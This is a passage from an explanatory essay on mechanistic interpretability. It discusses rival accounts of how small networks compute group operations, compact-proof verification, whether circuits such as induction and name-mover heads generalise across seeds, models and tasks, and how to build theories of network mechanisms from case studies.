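The sum penalizes each vector that $g$ moves forwards along the direction $a$. The right answer has no penalty because its $g$ moves nothing. Any other $g$ rearranges the five vectors, so if some move backwards along $a$, others must move forwards. As long as the five vectors sit at different points along $a$, every wrong answer gets a lower score. The ReLU does what the first account attributed to matrix multiplication, without a separate step that multiplies $\rho(x)$ by $\rho(y)$.

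Besides reconciling the rival accounts, this one explains a result that had puzzled Chughtai and colleagues. Their networks learned the standard representation much more often than another of the same size, even though the other gives better performance for the same total weight. Wu and colleagues point out that the smallest set of vectors for the standard representation has 5 members, while the other needs 10, so a full circuit takes 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other. Across all the representations, the smaller this set is, the more often networks learn the representation.

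They also repeated the coset team's interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be correct, and the results went in the same direction. Since a wrong account could pass those tests, the original results were fairly weak evidence for the coset account.

### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Wu and colleagues wanted a stricter test than interventions, and they used a method from Jason Gross and colleagues called compact proofs. If someone understands how a network works, they should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input. The proof comes from a program, the verifier, which takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation and returns a minimum accuracy. The minimum must be valid even if the explanation is false. The verifier works in four steps:

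1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. It works out how far ahead the right answer is in the idealised network.
3. It calculates the most by which the real network's logits could differ from the idealised ones in a way that reduces this lead.
4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible reduction.

If the right answer leads by 3.0 in the idealised network, and the difference between the idealised and real networks can reduce that lead by at most 1.2, the real network must also get that input right. If the difference could reduce the lead by as much as 3.5, the verifier has to count the input as a failure, although the real network may answer it correctly.

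Verification takes less computation because the idealised network is symmetric. Its scores depend only on $x^{-1}zy^{-1}$, so checking one pair of inputs covers all 14,400. The verifier also needs an efficient way to carry out the third step. For a network with $m$ neurons and a group of $|G|$ operations, the work then grows as $m|G|^2$, compared with $m|G|^3$ for trying every pair of inputs.

The team trained 100 networks on $S_5$ and compared three verifiers:

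| Verifier | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset account | 0% | Not given |
| Account with sets of vectors | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. It reached at least 95% for 45 of the 100. On inspection, another 45 networks departed from the account. In some, the direction $a$ differed between neurons that should have shared it, and in others, neurons for some pairs of vectors were missing. The average guarantee for the 55 networks that fit the account was 91.7%.

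The unified account explains roughly half of these networks, although all of them show the properties that the two earlier teams reported. Wu and colleagues discovered this gap because their proofs kept failing. They suspect that the networks with missing pairs approximate the full sum in another way, but they don't have a complete account of how.

A tight guarantee is strong evidence because it covers every input and allows for the largest possible error. If the explanation had described the network badly, the third step would have found large differences and the guarantee would have been very weak. But the guarantee only measures how closely the network matches the idealised version, so a different explanation that leads to the same idealised network would be equally well supported.

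A loose guarantee is much harder to interpret. The explanation may be wrong, it may leave out details that the proof needs, or the verifier's assumptions may be too cautious. The coset account leaves many of the weights unspecified, so its verifier has to assume the worst case for all of them. Wu and colleagues wrote that verifier and acknowledge that some of its assumptions may have been stronger than necessary. The score of 0% shows that the coset account is incomplete as they formalised it, but it doesn't show that the cosets are absent, and Wu and colleagues' own account depends on them.

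### Is the pizza really a clock?

Another group, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the rival algorithms proposed for modular addition are also a single algorithm. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies, for example, that a number's remainders after division by 7 and 13 determine its remainder after division by 91. Each remainder picks out a coset, and the answer is the one number from 0 to 90 that is in both cosets.

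A prime modulus such as 113 has no factors to use, so they propose that networks use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that lie close together at a given frequency. In the example with $p = 7$, the answers with positive scores are 0, 1 and 2 at frequency 1, and 1, 4 and 5 at frequency 2. Only the right answer, 1, is in both sets.

The team trained plain MLPs and transformers with fixed or ordinary attention, each with one to four layers. In nearly all the one-layer networks, a single wave described the input to most neurons well. In deeper transformers, describing the neurons after the first layer required more complicated waves. Replacing neurons with the fitted waves usually left accuracy intact.

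They also proved a result about how many frequencies a network needs. Suppose it picks $m$ frequencies at random for a modulus $n$. With probability at least $\rho$ (here just a number), the right answer leads every other by more than $\delta m$ if

$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $n = 113$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the right-hand side is about 5.2, so six frequencies are enough. The network that Nanda's team analyzed used five. The formula implies that the number needed grows only logarithmically with the modulus, and the number of frequencies counted in trained networks closely fits a logarithmic curve.

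This prediction is the best support for the unified account. The idea of approximate cosets adds less than it seems to, because the definition allows any run of neighbouring numbers, however long, and the inputs that make a wave-following neuron positive automatically form such a run. The substantive finding is that so many different networks use neurons that follow waves. McCracken and colleagues also conjecture that networks trained on any group will use exact or approximate cosets, but they tested only modular addition. They take the coset findings to refute the representation account, although for $S_5$ the coset and representation accounts describe the same neurons.

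Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, reject the claim that clock and pizza are distinct circuits. They group all the neurons that share a representation and study the shape the group forms. They report that, across hundreds of circuits, networks with fixed attention and networks with trainable attention form equivalent shapes and carry out the same algorithm.

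Both sides can be right about their measurements. The pizza algorithm does have blind spots, and a researcher needs the extra factor in its formula to predict which inputs a stripped-down network will get wrong, but not to predict how many frequencies a network will learn. Whether the two are called one algorithm or two matters less than stating which predictions the shared description covers. For example, knowing that "both use waves and combine frequencies" lets a researcher predict some things, but not the blind spots.

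### Can theory predict the solution in advance?

All these accounts began with a trained network. A theory that predicted the solution from the training set-up would be a check that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the weights. The closest candidate concerns the margin, which is how far the right answer outscores the best wrong answer for a given total size of weights. Under some conditions, training that penalises large weights favours solutions with a wide margin.

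In the table for $p = 7$, the lead per frequency rises from 0.38 with one frequency to 0.80 with two and 1.17 with all three, so using every frequency gives the widest margin. Depen Morwani and colleagues proved a general version of this result for networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their inputs. Wu and colleagues add that, for other groups, the same theory yields the patterns the representation account describes. This is impressive because one can derive the waves and representations mathematically, without inspecting a trained network.

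But the theory doesn't cover the networks at the centre of the dispute. Those use ReLUs, and the ones trained on modular addition learn a handful of frequencies, whereas the best solution under the theory uses all of them. McCracken and colleagues found that adding either a second hidden layer or trainable embeddings to a simple network causes the drop from all the frequencies to a few, but they say they don't know why.

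### From toy tasks to language models

The researchers in these disputes could run the network on every possible input, and group theory gave them a complete list of patterns to look for. Stander and colleagues, for example, could search all 156 subgroups of $S_5$ for the best match to each neuron. Nobody can run a language model on every possible input, and nobody has such a list for ordinary language. Nanda and colleagues also warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply to small networks on one task.

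Compact proofs are also hard to apply to language models. "Accuracy on all inputs" has a clear meaning for a group, where the right answer is a matter of definition, but not for most of what a language model does. Even if the explanation was good, worst-case errors would probably add up over dozens of layers until the guarantee was worthless. The method might still work for narrow claims, such as a guarantee that one component copies any name it receives.

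Some of the content may carry over, because some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, as these small networks do with the numbers they add. But the clock and pizza algorithms both start from this circle, so finding it in a language model doesn't show how the model adds. Researchers would need to test a prediction on which the algorithms differ, such as whether the model becomes less certain when two days are on opposite sides of the circle.

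The way the group dispute developed is more likely to apply elsewhere than its mathematics. Both teams had evidence from ablations and from the weights, and neither had made an obvious mistake. More evidence of the same kind would not have helped, because both accounts predicted it. Researchers made progress by asking exactly what each neuron computes and how the neurons combine, and by running the old tests on a network where the account being tested was known to fail. They can do both with a language model, although it would be hard to build a realistic network that is known to work differently. Less encouragingly, about half of the networks trained on $S_5$ still lacked a full explanation after three detailed studies of networks with a single hidden layer.

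## When does a mechanism found in one network hold for others?

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues' account of networks trained on card shuffles fit only about half of the 100 networks they tested. If they had trained only one, they could easily have concluded that the account always holds or that it never does. Most case studies of language models rely on a single network, because few developers release several versions of a model that differ only in random seed.

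Psychologists call inquiry idiographic if it describes one case, as when a doctor works out why a patient fell ill, and nomothetic if it seeks general claims, as when an epidemiologist asks what causes the illness. Wang and colleagues' account of GPT-2 small is idiographic as it stands. Trott argues that the field's aims are mostly nomothetic, since its founders hoped to find circuits that many networks share. He thinks researchers would still need to generalise even if automated tools soon let them analyse every new model from scratch, because they would have a huge number of separate results and would need a way to say which models resemble each other, and in what respects.

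### What is the population?

Trott defines a model instance by its architecture, its starting weights and its training data. A claim about "other networks" is therefore ambiguous until someone says which of the three may vary. GPT-2 small is a single sample from the population of networks trained the same way with other seeds, but also from the populations of GPT-2 models of all sizes, transformers trained on English text, and language models in general.

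Seeds are the easiest case, because a researcher can draw them at random. Suppose that a mechanism is absent from a share $q$ of all seeds. The chance of finding it in all of $n$ randomly drawn seeds is then $(1-q)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest $q$ that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

$$q_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

A researcher who finds a mechanism in nine seeds out of nine can't rule out, at 95% confidence, that it is missing from as many as 28% of all seeds. For a single network the figure is 95%, so one case study shows that a mechanism can occur but gives almost no information about how often. Lowering the figure to 5% requires finding the mechanism in 59 seeds out of 59. The calculation assumes that the test for the mechanism never gives a false positive.

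Testing more seeds of one model doesn't show whether a mechanism holds for other architectures or training data. Researchers also can't sample architectures at random. Trott points out that the available models reflect research and commercial interests, so they are not a representative sample of possible models. He compares this to cognitive science, which drew conclusions about human minds largely from English speakers in Western, industrialised countries.

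### What makes two circuits the same?

Counting the networks that share a mechanism requires a criterion for when two networks share one. Heads can't be matched by number, because their order within a layer is arbitrary. Overlap between circuits is a poor guide even within one network. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with few edges in common were interchangeable, which they showed by running a circuit extracted from one set of inputs on another set. That test isn't available between networks, because the edges of one network don't exist in the other.

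Trott takes his approach from neurophysiology, where researchers match cells between animals by what the cells do, when they are active and what they connect to. He proposes five axes along which components of different networks might correspond.

| Axis | What the components share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | They meet the same definition of a function | Both copy the name they attend to |
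| Developmental | They form at a similar point in training | Both appear after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | They sit at a similar depth, in absolute or relative terms | Both are halfway through the layers |
| Relational | They interact with other components in the same way | Both read what a previous-token head has written |
| Configurational | They correspond to a similar region or shape in weight or activation space | Both use a circle to represent the days of the week |

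He considers only the functional axis strictly necessary. The others still matter because two components with the same function are less likely to share a label by accident if they also form at the same time and connect to the same neighbours. Induction heads do well on all five axes except the configurational one.

What a match on the functional axis shows depends on how the function is defined. For example, the definition of an induction head fits at least two mechanisms, so two networks could match functionally but find the earlier token in different ways. The relational axis would distinguish them, so it seems to me nearly as important as the functional axis for claims about a whole circuit rather than one head.

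### When and where a head appears

Trott tried out two of the axes, development and position, on heads that attend to the previous token, which supply the first half of the induction circuit. He used nine seeds of each of four Pythia models, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, at 16 checkpoints from training. Each network read ten English stories of about 1,000 words. For every head $h$, Trott calculated how much attention a token gives on average to the one before it,

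$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i, i-1),$$

where $A_h(i, i-1)$ is the attention from token $i$ to token $i-1$ in a sentence of $n$ tokens. He then followed the highest-scoring head in each network through training.

The score began to climb at around step 1,000, or roughly 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. One curve that depended only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variance across all the networks. The average correlation between trajectories was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for different sizes. In larger models, the score began to climb slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher.

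The head's position was less regular. In the smallest model it formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others, and across sizes it tended only loosely towards the middle layers. When Trott changed the measure of attention to the previous token, the findings about timing held but those about position did not.

The correlations are less impressive than they look, since any two curves that start low, rise once at about the same time and stay fairly high will correlate strongly. The networks also shared their training data and most of their training set-up, so the timing may be specific to how the Pythia models are trained. Trott measured only where heads attend, which, as he acknowledges, doesn't establish that they do the same job in every network. He deliberately chose an easy case, because if researchers couldn't find regularities in a simple head across near copies of one model, they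 would have little reason to look for them elsewhere.

### Different heads, same algorithm

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) focused mainly on function in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed four tasks, including indirect object identification, through the 300 billion tokens of Pythia's training. At each checkpoint, in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they used an automated search to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

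The heads in these circuits changed function during training. In Pythia-160m, head 4.6 became a Name Mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. The model's performance did not drop, because other heads took over that function.

To test whether the algorithm changed too, the team measured how much each step still depended on the heads that were supposed to carry it out. For the S-Inhibition heads, for example, they divided the effect of disabling those heads' influence on the Name Movers by the effect of disabling all earlier heads' influence on the Name Movers. These shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. They stayed steady as individual heads took on or lost these roles, and were also high in the larger models. Hu and colleagues cite this result to support their advice to look for the level of description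 that stays constant.

The match between models was incomplete. Pythia-160m does not use Duplicate Token heads, which the larger models use. In GPT-2 small, the heads that lower a name's logit work against the correct answer, while their counterparts in Pythia mostly lower the wrong name's logit and so favor the correct answer. Two heads that meet the same functional definition can therefore have opposite effects on the result.

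The method is also partly circular, because Tigges and colleagues counted a head only if it passed a test for a known role and ablating it hurt performance. This procedure finds familiar roles where they exist but misses any second route built from unfamiliar parts, and a share of 50% leaves room for one. The team also warns that all their models come from one family and that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

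### The same heads on other tasks

A mechanism can also generalise from one task to another within a network. If every task had its own circuit, a complete list of circuits would be no easier to understand than the network itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for reuse in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. They found the circuit for indirect object identification again in this model, with minor differences. They then studied a task that looks quite different, in which the prompt lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of the pencil.

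The two tasks use many of the same heads. In the colour task, Duplicate Token and induction heads detect that "pencil" occurs twice, and the Name Movers copy a colour to the output. Between these steps, the model uses heads that collect information about what is being asked, whereas the name task uses S-Inhibition heads. Of the 32 heads that were among the most important for at least one of the tasks, 25 (78%) were important for both. Circuits for different tasks don't always overlap like this. The published circuit for choosing a later year has essentially nothing in common with the one for names.

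GPT-2 Medium always names one of the three colours in this task, but it picks the right one only 49.6% of the time. Its S-Inhibition heads are active, but they attend to all the colours, including the right one, so they don't help the model choose. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and one Negative Name Mover head to attend to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%.

That number is easy to overinterpret, because the researchers had to know which colours were wrong in order to set the attention. A Negative Name Mover makes the model less likely to output whatever the head attends to, so forcing that head's attention alone brought accuracy to 78.1%. The S-Inhibition heads provide better evidence. Forcing only their attention raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the Name Movers, which the researchers had not intervened on, shifted their attention away from the wrong colours. Wang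 and colleagues' account of indirect object identification, developed for a different task in a smaller model, predicts this shift.

A circuit found on one version of a task may not carry over to another. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared circuits for variants of the same task and found that their strongest edges overlapped by 30% to 66% on average. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit found on one variant of an entity-binding task, where the model has to keep track of what belongs with what, had a faithfulness of 39% on another variant, compared with 93% for that variant's own circuit. The two circuits overlapped by 46%, which is within the usual range, so the overlap did not indicate that the first circuit would fail on the second variant.

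Partial transfer can also come from an uninteresting part of the task. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected heads using a symbolic version of a task and found that they also had an effect in an ordinary-language version. Both versions require a yes-or-no answer, so the step that produces this answer may be all that the heads have in common across them. The paper concludes that circuits can be reused, but that researchers should not assume either reuse or its absence in a new setting.

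Transfer is good evidence for a shared mechanism only when the components that transfer have a specific function. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in Qwen3-0.6B that mattered for questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, and by 24% on ten new questions, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The group generalises well by the usual standards, but replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed nothing, because the values are nearly the same whatever the question is. The neurons act like a constant that the model relies on, and Yavuz found no sign that they carry information about particular cities such as Paris or Stockholm.

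### Weak and strong universality

The boldest answer is the universality hypothesis, which Olah and colleagues proposed in 2020 and which holds that similar features and circuits form across models and tasks. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that they had seen curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse detail in four image classifiers with different architectures. Earlier researchers had found highly correlated neurons in different networks, but neurons that detect different features can also correlate, as a fur detector and a detector for dogs' bodies would. A proper test would characterise several features in many models and then check whether the same weights connect them in each.

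If the hypothesis held in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look up a new network's features in it. If it were mostly false, they would have to concentrate on a few important models and, as Olah and colleagues put it, "hope they stop changing every year".

Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which independently trained networks arrive at the same detailed features and circuits, from a weak version, in which they arrive at similar kinds of solution but the details depend on the model family and the task. If only the weak version is true, even a complete understanding of one model might not carry over to another.

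The evidence favours the weak version. Tigges and colleagues' results support it, as do studies listed by Bayat Makou and colleagues that found successor heads, which turn "Thursday" into "Friday", in several model families. Other findings count against the strong version. Networks trained on the same permutation group can learn different representations of it, and Pythia models of different sizes use somewhat different heads to pick out a name.

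*What, Where, and How* (2026) suggests that asking whether a mechanism is universal combines several questions that can have different answers. It compared two models of computer code and found that both had dedicated circuitry for the same concepts, but they processed those concepts at different depths, and the circuits built up differently over layers. Because it covered only two models, the study can't establish whether the architecture, the data or the starting weights caused the differences.

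Yavuz tested more recent models from three developers, Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B, on questions that need two steps, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and set them to the values they take when the model answers only the first step (France). The models then ranked the intermediate answer above the final one for 10 of 11, 10 of 11 and 8 of 10 questions, respectively. Doing the same to random neurons never had this effect.

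So small groups of neurons can redirect the answer in all three families, but the regularity is loose. Each question had its own group, whose effect carried over to rephrasings but was much weaker on other questions. The number of neurons needed also varied. For one question about *The Lion King*, the smallest sufficient set had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. Values from an unrelated question also did a lot of damage, so part of the effect is disruption. Three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters are a narrow basis for claims about much larger ones.

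### Extrapolating to a network nobody has examined

Researchers need to extrapolate from one network to another only when they can't run the full set of tests on the second, because its weights are private, it doesn't exist yet or the analysis would take too much compute. Tigges and colleagues, for example, skipped the circuit search for the two largest Pythia models because of the compute it required.

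Biologists face the same question when they test a drug on animals and want to know whether the result holds for humans. Trott's *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* reviews how the philosopher Daniel Steel treats this problem in *Across the Boundaries*. The simplest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a finding carries over unless there is a known reason it wouldn't. Oddly, this makes extrapolation easier to justify the less anyone knows about the two populations.

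A stricter policy would require evidence that the same mechanism operates in rats and humans. But to get that evidence, researchers would already have to know how the mechanism works in humans, and then they wouldn't need the rats. Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle.

His solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the chain of steps in the animal, then check the target only at the steps where an important difference is likely. Late steps are especially useful because, if any earlier difference would show up there, a match is evidence that the earlier steps also match, even when nobody can observe them.

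Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison that causes liver cancer in rats but not in mice. People exposed to it get cancer more often, but a controlled trial would be unethical. Researchers therefore compared how the three species break the poison down. The first phase is similar in all three, but in the second, mice detoxify it very effectively, while rats and humans do not. The researchers could conclude that the rat is the better guide to humans, without tracing the whole path to cancer in a person.

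The reply works if partial knowledge of the target is enough, as it was for aflatoxin. It helped that researchers already knew of the link between aflatoxin and human cancer, so they only had to use the mechanism to show that the link was causal. Khosrowi (2021), in *What's successful extrapolation*, argues that some extrapolations are much harder than others. Predicting an effect that nobody has yet seen in the target looks like one of the hard ones, and a claim about the circuits of next year's model is a prediction of that kind.

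Steel's condition about late steps is also hard to meet in neural networks. A researcher checking a new model might find late heads that attend to the right name and copy it. These heads would do so whether earlier heads had passed on the position of the repeated name or the name itself, and whether Duplicate Token heads or induction heads had detected the repetition. Because different earlier steps can lead to the same last step, a match at the last step is weak evidence about the earlier ones.

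It makes more sense to check the steps at which networks are known to differ. For indirect object identification, these include how a model detects the repeated name and whether the heads that lower a name's logit help or hurt. When the weights are private, a model's errors can provide some evidence about its mechanism. Prompts are enough to test whether repeating both names makes the model pick the wrong one more often, as happens with GPT-2 small. This weakness would be modest evidence for a similar mechanism, and a model that never made the mistake would probably be using a different mechanism or an additional one.

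Joshi and colleagues point to a formal version of this reasoning, causal transportability, in which a researcher lists every place where two populations may differ and derives which conclusions about one also hold for the other. The list is short for two training runs of one model that differ only in their random seed, but an outsider often can't write it for models from two companies, which may differ in architecture, data and training method.

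## What turns a collection of case studies into a theory?

To extrapolate from one network to another, researchers need to know which differences between networks matter. A case study of one network can't establish this, but a theory of a mechanism could, because it explains in general terms where the mechanism should occur, why, and what would count against the explanation. Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) complain in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* that case studies still dominate the field and are hard to compare or generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi wonder whether listing all of a model's features would teach researchers much more than a biologist learns by naming every beetle in an ecosystem without studying how the beetles evolved or interact.

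### Laws, families of models and schemas

On one view in the philosophy of science, a theory is a set of general laws from which particular facts follow. A law has to hold in every case, and not by accident. Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast the law that gases expand when heated with the statement that every member of a certain school board in 1964 was bald, which could be true only by coincidence. Interpretability has a few candidate laws, such as that the number of frequencies a network uses for modular addition seems to grow with the logarithm of the modulus. But networks that differed only in their random seed solved a card-shuffling task in more than one way, so a law about mechanisms that held without exception would probably have to be very vague.

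Patrick Suppes, Bas van Fraassen and Ronald Giere argued, in different ways, that a theory is a family of models. In Giere's version, scientists describe an idealised system, such as a frictionless pendulum, and claim that certain real systems resemble it in certain respects and to a certain degree. The compact proofs for card shuffles fit this view well, since they measured how far each real network departed from an idealised one. However, a researcher can know how closely 100 networks resemble the ideal without knowing how closely the next one will.

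A third option is a mechanism schema with scope conditions. The schema describes the parts, operations and organisation abstractly, and the scope conditions state the networks, tasks and inputs for which it should hold. A schema for induction heads might be that an earlier component records which token came before each position, and a later component uses that record to find a match and copy what followed. This schema implies that the mechanism needs more than one ordinary attention layer, because a single layer has no earlier component to draw on. Olsson and colleagues' one-layer models behaved as the schema predicts, both with the ordinary architecture and with a modified one that supplied the missing record.

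Schemas suit network mechanisms best, because networks have few regularities without exceptions but many recurring kinds of organisation. Using schemas doesn't rule out other approaches. An idealised network can be a schema with the details filled in, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that general laws can help explain and unify low-level findings.

A circuit diagram alone is not a theory in any of the three senses, though it is evidence a theory would have to explain. The diagram of the heads in GPT-2 small names parts of one network, so it contains no regularity that could hold elsewhere. It includes no claim about which other networks resemble GPT-2 small, and without descriptions of what the heads do, it isn't an instance of a schema.

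### Building a schema from cases

Inductive theory construction builds a schema from cases in six steps. The table arranges findings about indirect object identification in the order of these steps, although they come from separate studies.

| Step | Indirect object identification |
|---|---|
| 1. Choose cases that differ in one factor | Pythia models of different sizes, trained on the same data |
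| 2. Describe them in common terms | Roles such as "copies the name it attends to", instead of head numbers |
| 3. Find what stays the same | Detect the repeated name, steer late heads away from it, copy the other name |
| 4. State the schema and its limits | GPT-2 and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, on sentences built from templates |
| 5. Predict a new case | Another model that follows the schema should make more errors when both names are repeated |
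| 6. Revise on failure | Pythia-160m doesn't use Duplicate Token heads, so the schema must allow another way to detect repetition |

Changing one factor at a time matters most when researchers want to find a schema's limits. GPT-2 small and Pythia-160m are similar in size but differ in training data and some design details, so if only one has a certain attention head, researchers can't tell which difference is responsible. Cases that differ in many ways are more useful once researchers have a schema, because a mechanism that appears despite many simultaneous changes is likely to be general.

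The common terms in step 2 can be wrong. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to treat the choice of unit (neuron, feature, head or circuit) as a hypothesis. They cite a study of the prefrontal cortex in which researchers could still decode task information after excluding every neuron that was individually selective for it. Anyone who compared brains neuron by neuron would have missed this. Hu and colleagues suggest checking the neighbouring levels. After finding a selective neuron, a researcher can test whether the wider population carries the same information, and after finding a pattern across a population, whether a few neurons are enough.

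The revision in step 6 can make a theory too vague to test. Almost any result would be consistent with "some component detects the repetition somehow." A better revision leads to a new prediction. For instance, if only induction heads detect repetition in Pythia-160m, disabling them should harm that model more than it harms a larger model that also uses Duplicate Token heads.

Social scientists have long built theories from cases in this way. In 1989 the management scholar Kathleen Eisenhardt set out a method for case studies of organisations. Researchers choose cases for what they could add to the theory, often picking extremes such as a very successful firm and a failing one. They analyse each case separately, look for patterns across cases, and treat each further case as an experiment that can support or contradict the emerging hypothesis. They also compare their hypothesis with published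 findings, especially conflicting ones, and stop adding cases when new ones contribute little. Eisenhardt suggested that four to ten cases usually work well.

Interpretability researchers have an advantage over Eisenhardt because they can retrain a small network hundreds of times with one setting changed, while nobody can rerun a company's history with one decision changed. Ten cases are therefore very few for small networks, although they would be a lot for large language models. Eisenhardt's method also ends with hypotheses for others to test, whereas the six steps include a test. Her warning that theories built from rich data tend to become too complicated applies equally to networks, because researchers can always find another attention head to describe.

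### Does induction confirm anything?

Karl Popper denied that observed cases can make a general theory true or even probable. On his view, scientists can only try to refute a theory, and one that survives has passed its tests so far. A simple calculation shows where he is right. Let $p$ be the share of networks in some population that have a mechanism, and suppose that every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. If a researcher draws $n$ networks at random and finds the mechanism in all of them, then

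$$P(p > x) = 1 - x^{\,n+1}.$$

After nine successes in nine cases, the probability that more than 90% of networks in the population have the mechanism is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 0.65, and further successes push it towards 1. But the probability that every network has it stays at zero, however many cases are studied.

So on this starting assumption, cases never confirm a universal law, but they do confirm a claim about most networks in a stated population. A schema with scope conditions needs only the second kind of claim. (Someone who initially gives the universal law some probability above zero can confirm that too.)

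A Popperian could reply that the calculation assumes random sampling, and that next year's networks may not resemble this year's. That is true, and it is why the population needs to be stated. Step 5 doesn't depend on the calculation, though, because it involves predicting a new case and risking failure, which is what Popper asked for. And if surviving tests gave no reason to expect further success, as Popper held, researchers would have no reason to trust a well-tested schema over an untested one when they meet a new model.

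Another objection is that researchers choose cases because they look tidy. Suppose only one behaviour in five has a compact mechanism, and researchers publish only when they find one. Every published study would then report a compact mechanism, and a theorist who compared them would wrongly conclude that all behaviours have one. The objection is strong against general claims about how orderly networks are, but much weaker against the claim that a particular mechanism exists.

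Tidy cases are a sensible place to start, and Eisenhardt recommended cases where the process is easy to see. To correct the bias this introduces, researchers have to choose later cases before knowing how they will turn out, and count the failures. The clock and pizza study and the study of compact proofs for card shuffles both did some of this by reporting how many networks their accounts didn't fit.

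### Which theory is better?

If two theories both survive these steps, Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose choosing between them by their explanatory virtues, properties that make a theory more likely to be true. They draw these virtues from Bayesian philosophy, Thomas Kuhn, David Deutsch and the covering-law tradition. In the table, $E$ is an explanation, $x_T$ is the data researchers used to build it, and $x_I$ is later data.

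| Virtue | Definition |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | $P(x_T \mid E)$, how probable the explanation makes the known data |
| Precision | The log-probability that the explanation would give to the data on average if it were true |
| Co-explanation | How much better it accounts for several findings together than separately |
| Unification | The same quantity, averaged over the data that could have occurred |
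| Fruitfulness | $P(x_I \mid E)$, how probable it makes new data |
| Simplicity | Few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates it |
| Hard-to-varyness | Small changes to the explanation make it worse |
| Nomologicity | It uses or yields general laws |

They regard simplicity, hard-to-varyness and fruitfulness as the most important for choosing between theories that are already causal and falsifiable.

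Co-explanation is easiest to see with two findings. Suppose an explanation gives each a probability of 0.5 separately and a probability of 0.4 together. Its co-explanation is

$$\log_2 \frac{0.4}{0.5 \times 0.5} = \log_2 1.6 \approx 0.68 \text{ bits}.$$

An explanation that treats the findings as unrelated gives them a joint probability of 0.25 and scores zero. A rival that gives each finding an independent probability of 0.9 also scores zero, but it gives the pair a probability of 0.81, about twice 0.4. Co-explanation is therefore a reason to prefer a theory only when its overall accuracy is also considered.

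Hard-to-varyness is meant to catch theories that survive by adding exceptions. An explanation has this virtue if no small edit to it increases

$$hv(E) = \log P(x_T \mid E) - k(E),$$

where $k$ measures complexity. Suppose a schema gives each of 100 training runs a 90% chance of having a mechanism, and one run lacks it. Adding "except in run 37" removes the surprise, which is worth $\log_2 10$, or 3.3 bits. But picking out one run in 100 takes $\log_2 100$, or 6.6 bits, so the exception makes the theory worse. Now suppose that ten runs lack the mechanism, all of them trained without a certain penalty on large weights. A single condition that covers all ten is worth 33 bits. If it takes 15 bits to state, the revised schema is better, and the original was too easy to improve.

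The result depends on how researchers measure complexity, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge is an open question. The formula also uses only the known data, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the virtue partly in terms of success on new data. Because the formula compares a theory only with close variants, a poor theory can score well if all those variants are worse.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that current methods neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and general laws. Researchers usually study circuits one at a time and rarely give an account credit for using the same parts in two tasks. Sparse autoencoders can be easy to vary, since an analyst can add features to the dictionary without much justification. Scoring an autoencoder by its description length instead of its number of active features discourages some of this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think compact proofs do better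 because they are judged on both the tightness of the guarantee and the shortness of the proof. These ratings are informed judgements based on a rubric. Calculating the probabilities for a real circuit would be much harder.

### Linear representation and superposition

The linear representation hypothesis, that networks store variables along directions, is one of the field's most general claims. In its strictest form, the claim is that every feature has a single direction, and the distance along it gives the feature's strength. Some language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which refutes the strictest form as a universal claim because a single direction cannot preserve the cyclic order of the seven points.

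A looser form allows each variable a few directions. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so finding a variable within two of them is informative, but a version that allowed all 768 would rule out nothing. The looser form still rules out variables that depend on scale in a way that no set of directions can isolate. Some small recurrent networks do appear to store sequences this way, with different items at different scales along the same directions.

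Defenders can justify restricting the hypothesis to transformers because attention heads are built to read directions. Even for transformers, the hypothesis is hard to refute, since failing to find a direction for a variable doesn't show that the network stores the variable in some other way.

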